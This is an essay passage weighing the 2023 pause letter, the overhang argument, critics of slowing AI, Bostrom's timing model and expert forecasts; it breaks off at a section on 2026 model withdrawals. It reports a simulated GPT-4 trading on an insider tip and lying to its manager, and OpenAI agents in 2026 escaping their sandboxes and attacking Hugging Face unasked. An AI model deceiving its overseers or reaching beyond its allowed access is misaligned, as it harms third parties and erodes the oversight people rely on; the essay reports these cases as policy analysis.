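In March 2023 more than a thousand people, many of them AI researchers, asked companies to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. No company did. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the request was far too small. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for slower progress, but Amodei (2026) still maintained in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause would have made little sense in 2023.

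### What the letter asked for

The letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit organisation that campaigns to reduce catastrophic risks from technology. Its founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype. The letter is dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the strongest model then available to the public.

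FLI wanted all AI laboratories to pause training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4". It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include every key developer. If the companies could not arrange this quickly, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Other AI research could continue, and people could keep using existing products.

FLI presented the dangers as questions, asking whether people should let machines flood the world with propaganda, whether they should automate every job, including the fulfilling ones, and whether they should build nonhuman minds that might replace them and risk losing control of civilisation. OpenAI had written that independent review before training might become important "at some point", and FLI replied that this point had come.

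During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety rules, and independent experts would audit compliance. The rules would have to be strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". This standard puts a heavy burden of proof on the developer, as the Wingspread version of the precautionary principle does. Meanwhile, governments would set up regulators, track large pools of computing power, make developers liable for harm and pay for safety research.

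Fortune (2023) counted over 1,100 signatures when the letter became public, and the total eventually passed 31,000. The signers included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, as well as Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. A few early signatures were fake, which FLI said happened because the letter leaked before it was ready to check them.

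FLI cited the Asilomar conference as a precedent, but unlike some members of Berg's committee, most of the letter's signers were not halting their own work. Only a handful of companies could train a model stronger than GPT-4 in 2023, and their chief executives did not sign.

### Too little, or the wrong dangers

Yudkowsky explained in TIME why he refused to sign. He expected that using anything like current methods to build an AI much smarter than people would kill everyone on Earth. It had taken more than 60 years to get from the first ideas about AI to GPT-4, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. Researchers would also have to succeed on the first attempt, since nobody would survive to learn from a failure. He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with a limit on computing power that governments would lower over time. He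 thought governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban, even at some risk of nuclear war. He still considered a six-month pause better than nothing.

FLI asked for "at least" six months, and it conceded in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the work would "undoubtedly take longer". It hoped a pause would get rival companies talking and give politicians a reason to act. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defended the pause on similar grounds in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*. He expected it to slow progress very little but valued the precedent it would set.

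The length of the pause therefore didn't match its purpose. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, the economics writer Matthew Barnett doubted that companies could prove their systems safe within decades, let alone six months. If FLI meant its standard of proof seriously, it was asking for something much closer to Yudkowsky's ban than its call for a six-month pause suggested.

Other critics thought FLI was worried about the wrong things. The letter's first footnote cites a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, and its listed authors objected within days. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) accused FLI of "fearmongering and AI hype". They argued that talk of powerful digital minds makes the products sound more capable than they are, shifts responsibility from the companies to the machines, and distracts from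 harm that people already suffer, such as the exploitation of workers, the taking of artists' work and the spread of synthetic media. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and be accountable for what their products do. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to FLI, and Margaret Mitchell, one of the group, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that FLI's priorities suited its supporters.

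FLI answered that people could work on both kinds of harm, and that it had supported European AI legislation. The critics were right that a pause in training would do nothing for people whom existing systems were harming. Their case for calling the other risks imaginary is weaker now, because by 2026 OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, a modest version of the loss of control that FLI described. Despite the tone of the dispute, both groups wanted labels on synthetic media and thought developers should have to show that their products were safe.

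### Who gains when the leader stops

Mitchell also complained that nobody knew what counted as "more powerful than GPT-4". FLI suggested measuring power by the amount of computation used in a training run. But any threshold set at GPT-4 would have held back OpenAI more than anyone else. In *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, the software engineer Diomidis Spinellis pointed out that some of the signers worked for organisations that would have time to catch up.

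FLI thought six months was too short for competitors to catch up, and it was probably right, but only narrowly. In December 2023, nine months after GPT-4 came out, Google announced a model that outscored it on most standard tests, so a six-month pause would have used up most of OpenAI's lead.

Some critics worried more generally that careful developers would obey a pause while careless ones carried on. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, predicted that the least cautious scientists would move to countries without a pause, or work remotely for laboratories there. FLI replied that the pause had to include all the key developers, and that a joint public promise would relieve each of them of the pressure to keep up. But FLI had no way to make any of them join.

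### The overhang argument

The most technical objection was that a pause might make later progress more abrupt. Better models come partly from more computing power and partly from better training methods, and a ban on large training runs does not stop chipmakers from improving their chips or researchers from testing new methods on small models. Once the ban ends, developers can use all these improvements at once in a very large training run. People in the field call this accumulated potential an *overhang*.

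Suppose AI would gain one point of ability a year for ten years without a ban. If a ban holds it at zero for nine years and it then gains ten points in the tenth, people face the same AI on the same date. But they will have had hardly any time to study the faults of the models in between while the damage was still small.

The size of the jump depends on the length of the pause. Between 2006 and 2021 the computing power that a dollar could buy doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, it would rise by 15% during a six-month pause, by a factor of 2.3 in three years and by a factor of 16 in ten. One commenter on the essay *Against argument from overhang risk* arrived at a far larger figure for three years:

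- 64 times as much computing power for the same money;
- another factor of 64 from better methods;
- a factor of 8 from bigger budgets.

These factors multiply to make the first training run after the pause effectively about 32,000 times larger. The figure for chips looks much too high, because it assumes three new generations in three years, each four times as good as the last.

These objections carry little weight against the six-month pause that FLI requested. A pause of that length could hardly build up more than six months of delayed progress, and GPT-4 had come out almost three years after GPT-3.

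For longer pauses, it matters whether developers would catch up. The essay argues that they would not, at least not quickly. If the biggest customers stopped training large models, chipmakers would invest less, fewer people would enter the field, and laboratories would still have to work through many steps in sequence when they resumed. An overhang also takes time away from safety researchers only if developers use it up faster than they would have made the same progress without a pause. The commenters replied that chips have plenty of other buyers, including people who want to run existing models.

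In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger went through several hundred graphs of technological progress and found no good example of an overhang. The closest was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the war and did not properly resume until 1963, when somebody put a jet engine in a car. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft in the meantime. Speeds then rose very fast for two years but did not quite reach the old trend. Heninger suspects that overhangs are rare because governments seldom lift a ban completely, and because investors and talented people drift away while it lasts.

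Heninger's search is only somewhat reassuring, because few of those technologies had been through a sudden ban followed by a sudden release, so there were few chances for an overhang to appear. He still considers one plausible for AI. Barnett adds that the longer a pause lasts, the bigger the jump people will expect at the end, and the less willing they may be to end it. Governments could limit the problem by raising the permitted size of training runs in steps, but they would have to plan this before the pause began, and Belrose doubted that politicians would manage a careful exit.

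### "What would you do with the extra time?"

In September 2023 a group of people who all considered AI dangerous debated whether to pause it. The blogger Scott Alexander reported on Astral Codex Ten that the organisers could find no one to defend a plain six-month pause, although many participants had signed the letter. Most people thought companies would need more than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI could therefore have agreed to much of what FLI wanted while changing almost nothing, so its agreement would have achieved little. Google was in a different position because it was already training a rival to GPT-4.

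Many of the debaters cared more about when to pause. Researchers working on *alignment*, getting AI to do what people intend, learn more from advanced models than from weak ones. Belrose thought the theoretical work done before such models existed had been mostly wasted, or worse. On this view, the best time for a six-month pause is the last six months before AI becomes dangerous, and a country should pause for slightly less time than its lead over its rivals. Alexander called this the "surgical pause" and noted its obvious weakness, which is that perhaps nobody will recognise the right moment when it comes.

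Others proposed that the pause last until a specific task was finished. David Manheim, who works on AI policy, suggested using the pause to set up a regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration. It would approve small systems with little scrutiny and examine the most powerful ones closely, and the pause would end when the regulator was ready. Setting it up would probably have taken far more than six months, since the US government took over three years to replace its 2014 pause on gain-of-function research with a system of review.

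### What happened instead

In May 2023 Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" (Goudarzi, 2023), but neither stopped training. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, two weeks before the letter's date, and it released a rival to ChatGPT in November. Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, who also signed the letter, released a language model in April, though it was much weaker than GPT-4. Neither product broke the letter's terms, but Musk's conduct in particular made Spinellis's suspicion more plausible.

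When the six months ended, the Future of Life Institute (2023) complained that the companies admitted a pause might be needed but would not say when or how. It now asked for a register of large computing clusters, compulsory audits and licences for powerful models. But Tegmark said in an interview that AIPressRoom excerpted that "the key goal of the letter was to mainstream the conversation", and he thought it had done that.

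Governments did become more active. Seven American companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July. President Biden ordered developers to share test results in October, and 28 countries promised to cooperate at the Bletchley Park summit in England in November. In *The Pause Letter*, Aguirre (2024) listed the order, the summit and the European Union's AI Act as progress. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the letter. The European Commission had proposed its law in 2021, and ChatGPT would have alarmed politicians even without the letter. None of these measures required anyone to pause, and Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

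Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, put his job on hold and founded the protest group PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. The group wants an international agency that would let developers train powerful general systems only if they can guarantee the systems are safe. It began with a small protest outside Microsoft's office in Brussels, and a year later it held protests in thirteen countries before a summit in Seoul. In March 2026 it joined FLI, trade unions and religious groups in backing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). FLI, which had asked for a six-month pause in 2023, called for a ban on superintelligence in 2025.

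### Was 2023 too early?

Some sceptics regard the letter as a false alarm. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) observes that three years later humans are still around and American unemployment is only 4.3%. This counts against anyone who expected GPT-4's immediate successors to be catastrophic, but it provides little evidence about the main fear, which concerned systems nobody had yet built.

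Amodei's criticism is different, because he shares the fear. He argues that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent, so studying their alignment was like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Today's models, he says, are an "almost endless gold mine of insight". Altman also wants a slower pace now, according to Reece (2026), in *Pacing the frontier*, and Musk responded favourably too, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

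Amodei is mostly right that alignment researchers could learn much more from a pause now than in 2023, but he exaggerates the difference. In November 2023, Apollo Research put GPT-4 in charge of a simulated share portfolio and gave it an illegal insider tip. The model sometimes traded on the tip and then lied to its manager about the reason. Researchers could have used six more months to study that model, though they could also study it without a pause.

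Another answer to his question is that laws, inspectors and secure data centres take years to set up, however clever the models are. Holden Karnofsky, who had funded much of the early work on AI safety, made this point in *We're not ready* in 2023. He wrote that the world would pause at once if it were up to him, partly because adequate information security alone could take years, though he was less sure about a partial pause. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* gives an example of the delay. California passed SB 53, a fairly mild transparency law, in September 2025, 34 months after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Amodei now fears that a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

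A pause in 2023 would not necessarily have produced those institutions. Governments could have built them while training continued, and had three and a half years to do so before Amodei's essay, seven times as long as the pause FLI requested. Another six months might have passed without them too. The best argument that a pause would have helped is that, if training could resume only once the rules were ready, the companies would have wanted them finished quickly. Without a pause, the companies had every reason to let the discussion drag on.

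Waiting too long is also a danger. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who signed the letter in 2023, compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he repeats that merely slowing down is not enough: "You need to stop the car!" Those who preferred to wait have been fortunate so far, since the incident that changed Amodei's mind hurt nobody, but they could not have known in 2023 that the first serious warning would do so little harm.

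Amodei's own plan partly undercuts his claim. Its first step is to let outside evaluators work inside AI companies with nearly the same access as employees, and he notes that banks already have something similar. FLI had asked for independent auditors in 2023. Evaluators would have had less to find then, but companies could have used the time to learn how to work with them.

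## Those who see little risk, and the cost of delay

Many well-informed people think AI companies should not slow down at all, though their reasons differ. Some expect AI to change society gradually enough for people to adapt. Others think current methods cannot produce a machine that escapes human control. A few accept that the danger may be large but think a long delay would cause more deaths than it prevented.

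### AI as a normal technology

The case for gradual change comes mostly from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, who published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* with Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect very large effects, but spread over decades and under human control.

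Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and adopting those products, but commentators often treat a new ability as if it were already in use. Narayanan gives an example of each step in slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*. Large language models are an invention, and an AI code editor is a product made with one. Early adopters use the editor to write simple apps. Much later, people may reorganise their work and lives around personalised software.

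Every step takes time. A model can pass the bar exam, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions. Hospitals have reason to be careful with new tools, since a widely used program for predicting sepsis missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners had rebuilt them around many small motors instead of one large engine, which took about forty years.

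If AI spreads this slowly, people will have time to notice problems and fix them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer *resilience*, the ability of a society to absorb harm and recover from it, to limits on development. Ways to build resilience include repairing software faster, screening orders for synthetic DNA and reporting accidents. These measures help no matter who has the dangerous model, whereas a limit on development fails once somebody gets around it. As training becomes cheaper, more people can get around the limits, so the limits have to become harsher. They also concentrate power in the few organisations still allowed to build AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think such limits would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

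*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that effects that start gradually may not stay gradual, and that a slow start doesn't make AI continuous with older inventions. It still accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about policy, arguing that an abnormal technology makes it even riskier for the West to fall behind.

A more serious problem is that slow adoption mainly protects people from AI that can do harm only after cautious customers adopt it. If a hospital takes ten years to trust an AI doctor, that doesn't slow down a thief who uses AI to hack computers. AI companies can also use their own models for research without waiting for customers to adopt them. Resilience partly protects against the thief, because better-defended computers are harder to break into, but it helps less if an AI company loses control of its own model.

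The evidence since 2025 is mixed. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, reviewed eighteen months of them in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He noted that AI had not yet had large effects on economic output or employment, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but that people were taking it up faster than most forecasters had thought. By the end of 2025 they were using AI for 5.7% of work tasks, against a typical forecast of 4%.

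### What Kapoor and Narayanan now concede

In November 2026 the two joined Rishi Bommasani to announce a new research organisation. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and say that adapting to it will take "dramatic institutional change". This is a smaller retreat from the 2025 essay than it sounds, since that essay had already compared AI to electricity and anticipated far more advanced systems.

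Their view has changed more on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. In the 2025 essay, they rejected the idea of a sudden takeoff and saw no need to plan for one. They now take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to make measuring it their first research question, because they want early warning if it happens. They also accept that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time", though they say this about limits on the use of AI as well as on its development.

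They still think the best-known measurements are misleading. AI has improved fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming, and they see a "growing chasm" between these tasks and open-ended work. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test as models improve, so the result could change quite soon.

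This makes their view easier to test. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from 2025, had argued that a disappointing model was a poor reason to accept their thesis, which concerned society rather than any one model, and by the same reasoning an impressive model is a poor reason to reject it. But if AI agents start doing open-ended research well, the companies that own them could speed up their own work without waiting for others to adopt AI, and slow adoption in hospitals and law firms would offer little reassurance.

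### LeCun and the limits of current methods

Yann LeCun has "zero concerns" about the summer's incidents with AI agents and doesn't worry at all about extinction, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist and now runs his own company, AMI Labs. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for work on the methods behind today's AI. His fellow winners, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, are both deeply worried about AI.

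LeCun has argued for years that language models learn about the world secondhand, through text. An animal can predict what will happen if it jumps or pushes something, and it uses such predictions to plan. He thinks AI will need the same ability before it can act competently on its own, and that making language models bigger won't provide it. In an early 2025 survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents also thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AI as generally capable as a person.

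LeCun has also argued mathematically that language models should nearly always fail at long tasks. A language model writes its answer one piece at a time. If each piece has an independent chance *e* of going wrong, and no mistake can be undone, an answer of *n* pieces stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, that is 37% for a hundred pieces and about 0.004% for a thousand.

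This argument has held up poorly. The evaluation group METR measures how long a task can take a skilled person before a model's success rate on it falls below 80%. Most forecasters in 2025 expected this length to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that it did so in April. A three-hour task takes a model many steps. The formula fails because models can notice and correct their mistakes.

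At a press event in Seoul on 12 October, LeCun said that current AI merely reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software development, according to the Korean news site iNews24. But software development is the skill that an AI needs to break into computers or to help build its successor, so the exception covers much of what people fear about AI.

LeCun's better argument is about engineering. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun blames the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the sealed-off computer environments that should have contained the agents, and considers such incidents entirely preventable. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, likewise held OpenAI's management responsible. LeCun also told his audience in Seoul that AI would improve gradually in many fields, so no machine would suddenly gain superhuman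 powers. He thinks that with proper standards, developing AI should be safer than building jet aircraft.

Bad sandboxes may well explain how the agents got out, but not why they attacked. LeCun says the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", but nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. Presumably he means that they were pursuing their assigned task by whatever means worked. Alignment researchers worry about exactly this behavior, which doesn't require a wish to dominate anyone. The comparison with jets is also less reassuring than it sounds. Aircraft makers have to convince a regulator that a design is safe before it carries passengers, and they learned many of their lessons from crashes that killed a few hundred people at a time.

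In *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, calls superintelligence a science-fiction term that is fine for idle discussion but very harmful once it dominates public debate. He prefers to study AI as part of an economy. He describes the young people who sound the alarm as naive, with little experience of engineering real products, and says that resigning in public lets them feel virtuous. That may be true of some of them, but it does not answer the warnings of Hinton and Bengio, who have built such systems for as long as he has.

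### GPT-2 and the argument from past false alarms

People who doubt the warnings often point to OpenAI's treatment of GPT-2, a language model announced in February 2019. GPT-2 could write several fairly coherent paragraphs from a short prompt, which was new. OpenAI worried that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and abuse. It published a small version and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It called this an experiment in responsible disclosure and promised to review it in six months.

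It then released larger versions in stages. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is a rough measure of the model's size.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters in the released version |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) |

Between stages, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse, shared the larger versions with outside researchers and worked on software to detect the model's writing. The delay gave OpenAI less control than it had hoped. In June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had reproduced the full model and would publish it, but he changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, published their own version. They had used about $50,000 worth of computing and wanted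 to show that anyone with a similar budget could do the same.

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though its partners had found that misuse was possible. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. In a Cornell study, readers gave articles by the full model a credibility score of 6.9 out of 10, barely above the 6.7 for the version released in August. Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's health insurance for the poor and submitted them to a government website. They made up more than half of the comments, and in a later test people could not tell them from human ones. Weiss told the officials and withdrew them.

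LeCun mocked OpenAI's decision at the time, saying that babies might also grow up to spread fake news and nobody proposes to stop having them. Other researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and of withholding what academics needed to check its work.

The fear was exaggerated for this particular model. The full version has been public since November 2019 and has done little harm, so the staged release can't be what prevented harm. Whether the caution was a mistake depends on what OpenAI could have known in February, and a harmless outcome is very weak evidence against a tentative warning. Suppose OpenAI put the chance of serious misuse at 10% and its critics put it at 1%. A harmless outcome then had a 90% chance on OpenAI's view and a 99% chance on the critics' view, so it favours the critics by a factor of only 1.1. If OpenAI had been 90% sure of serious misuse, the same outcome would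 be strong evidence against its warning, favouring the critics by a factor of almost ten.

Holding back the model also did little harm. Outsiders waited nine months for a text generator, and some spent the time learning how to detect its output. The main harm was to the credibility of OpenAI and of anyone who gave a similar warning later.

Propagandists did eventually use language models. In May 2024 OpenAI reported closing the accounts of five covert influence campaigns that had used its much stronger later models, though none had attracted much of an audience. So the warning was right about a real kind of misuse several years early, but it probably overrated the effect, because propagandists already had enough text and have more trouble getting people to read it.

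Sceptics have also collected mistaken forecasts by the people who now give warnings. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026) cites Hinton's 2016 prediction that AI would outperform radiologists within about five years, and his conclusion that hospitals should stop training them. Hinton admits he was wrong, and hospitals still need plenty of radiologists. The mistake is a good example of what Narayanan and Kapoor describe, since Hinton reasoned straight from what AI could do with an image to what would happen to a profession. It should lower confidence in his forecasts about jobs and timing, but it has less bearing on whether companies can control AI much cleverer than today's. The false alarms outside AI have even less bearing on that question.

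### What delay would cost

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any slowdown in AI would cost lives, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved "is a form of murder". He called the precautionary principle an enemy that would have prevented nearly all progress since the discovery of fire. In an earlier essay, he argued that AI is only code, with no more will of its own than a toaster, that safety rules would protect large companies, and that China would not wait.

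About 170,000 people die every day. If AI were going to prevent nearly all of these deaths from some date onwards, delaying that date by six weeks would mean about seven million more deaths. If AI adds one percentage point a year to the growth of a world economy of about $115 trillion, a six-week delay also leaves the world poorer by about $130 billion a year until it catches up.

These figures are upper limits, because they assume that each week of delay in training a model delays its benefits by a week. This is doubtful for medicine because, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, new drugs spend years in clinical trials. If the trials hold up a cure, having a smarter model six weeks sooner may not bring the cure forward by six weeks. People who believe that AI will spread slowly should therefore think that a short pause does little harm. Andreessen's argument requires AI to be powerful enough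 for a delay to be deadly, yet so harmless that nobody needs the extra time. This could be true, but an intelligence that could end most disease would also be useful to someone who wanted to cause it.

Enforcing a pause would also have drawbacks. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports a November discussion at which Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in frontier training. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied that a training ban would require "an exhaustive surveillance state". That seems exaggerated while frontier training needs enormous data centres, which are hard to hide, but it would become more accurate if the same training could one day run on ordinary computers.

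### Bostrom's calculation

Nick Bostrom is a more surprising critic of long delays. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) did more than almost any other to persuade people that AI could end humanity. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. He reasons that everyone alive today will die without some great medical advance, so people should compare the risk of the operation with the risk of the illness.

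He starts with simple assumptions:

- only people who are already alive count;
- they have 40 years left on average;
- a successful superintelligence would cure ageing, so that they would live about 1,400 more years, the expectation of somebody who always had a healthy 20-year-old's risk of death;
- a failure would kill everyone immediately.

Let *x* be the chance of failure. Building superintelligence at once gives an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years of remaining life, and never building it gives 40. Building it gives the higher average if *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. This limit depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33%.

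A choice between now and never is not very realistic, so Bostrom goes on to ask how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes these results, among others:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Wait 14.3 years |
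| 10% | Launch at once | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |

The eight-month answer is easy to check. At a risk of 20%, a year of research that removes a tenth of the risk raises the chance of success by two percentage points. In the same year about one person in forty dies, and each of them loses an 80% chance of a very long life, which is also a loss of two points, so waiting roughly breaks even. Once the risk has dropped to about 19%, the deaths outweigh the progress, and the model recommends going ahead. At a risk of 50%, a year of research adds five points and the loss from deaths is little more than one, so it is worth waiting for years.

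Some of the answers depend on assumptions about which people reasonably differ. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the recommended delay grows from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the recommendation goes back to launching at once. The best timing also differs between individuals, since a sick 80-year-old has more reason to hurry than a healthy child.

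The strongest objection is that Bostrom leaves out everyone who might have been born later, whose lives an extinction would also prevent. One commenter compared this to advising a person who would kill anybody to go on living, and added that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have staked humanity's future on slim hopes of immortality. Others replied that most people do care far more about their living relatives than about distant descendants. Bostrom answered that he was examining one component of a reasonable view and did not endorse it as the whole. In 2003 he had argued that, if future people count, even a very long delay could be worthwhile for a small reduction in the risk of extinction.

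Even on his narrow assumptions, Bostrom favours a pause in many of his scenarios. The best plan in these is to develop a system capable of superintelligence quickly, then wait for months or a few years before putting it to full use. He expects safety research to go fastest just after such a system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. This plan resembles the "surgical pause" from the debate over the 2023 letter, and it is just as hard to know when to pause. Building first and pausing afterwards would also be dangerous if the system could escape during testing.

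Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. A pause that comes too early may make people unwilling to accept another. An exemption for national security may move the work into secret military programmes. A brief moratorium may turn into a permanent ban because there is always some reason to put off the launch. These are good reasons to give a pause an end condition and to be careful about exemptions.

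### How far experts disagree

Individual estimates of the chance that AI kills everyone cover almost the whole range. LeCun's is effectively zero. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining Britain's AI Security Institute, puts it at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026). Paul Christiano, who helped invent the main method for training chatbots on human feedback, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

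The largest published survey of AI researchers, run by AI Impacts in October 2023 with 2,778 participants, found a median estimate of about a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* also cites this figure. Estimates varied widely, and between 38% and 51% of participants, depending on how the question was worded, gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance.

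The answers about timing show why a single forecast deserves little weight. The median respondent expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, which is nearly the same thing, respondents gave a median of 2116. In a similar survey fourteen months earlier, the two medians were 2060 and 2164. Katja Grace, who runs these surveys, maintains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that critics underrate the surveys' methods. She may be right about the sampling, but sampling can't make up for respondents' lack of a settled opinion.

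A smaller survey from early 2025 suggests one reason for the disagreement. Severin Field questioned 111 AI experts and found two broad groups, one that saw future AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an agent that could escape control. Only 21% had heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The experts least worried about catastrophe tended to know the least about such ideas. This may be because learning about them makes people worry, or because people who already worry read more about them.

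Opinion on policy has shifted further than this spread might suggest. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A researcher can support either step without expecting a catastrophe.

### Errors about speed and errors about danger

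The forecasting record is clearer about the speed of progress. Todd compared forecasts from several groups with what happened:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
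| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI researchers did better but still underestimated it. Heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months usually took six to eighteen. Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's but still far too low.

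Some forecasters erred in the other direction. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, described AI taking over its own development during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario and found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace they had described, an estimate they later raised to 75%. At 65% of that pace, AI would take over its own development between late 2027 and mid-2029.

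In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a median 0.38% chance of AI causing extinction by 2100, against 3% for AI experts. They also gave only a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it reached that standard in July 2025. Underestimating the speed of progress does not show that they were also wrong about the danger. When the institute checked the tournament's short-term questions, it found no clear relation between people's accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk.

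Evidence of faster progress need not bring sceptics and pessimists into agreement, because danger depends on more than speed. Suppose a sceptic gives a 20% chance that superhuman AI will arrive by 2030 and a 1% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe, which makes the overall risk 0.2%. A pessimist who agrees about the date but puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% gets 10%. If both see benchmark scores that show faster progress than they expected and raise the 20% to 80%, their estimates become 0.8% and 40%. The pessimist's estimate is still fifty times the sceptic's, because the benchmark scores don't measure whether people can control such a system.

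Speed can also affect that second number, since faster progress leaves less time for safety research, although better AI may help with the research. Even if the sceptic learns nothing about control, the news about speed may change what the sceptic should do. In the first section's main example, a pause was worthwhile if the chance of disaster was above 0.4%, and the sceptic's estimate has risen from 0.2% to 0.8%.

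## Models withdrawn and training halted in 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models because it feared people would misuse them. Over the next four months OpenAI twice stopped training its most advanced models because its AI agents had escaped from the environments meant to contain them. (An AI agent is a model that acts by itself, for example by running programs or visiting websites.) Many AI companies had already published policies for dangers like these, but most did not specify when a company would have to stop.

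### What the companies had promised

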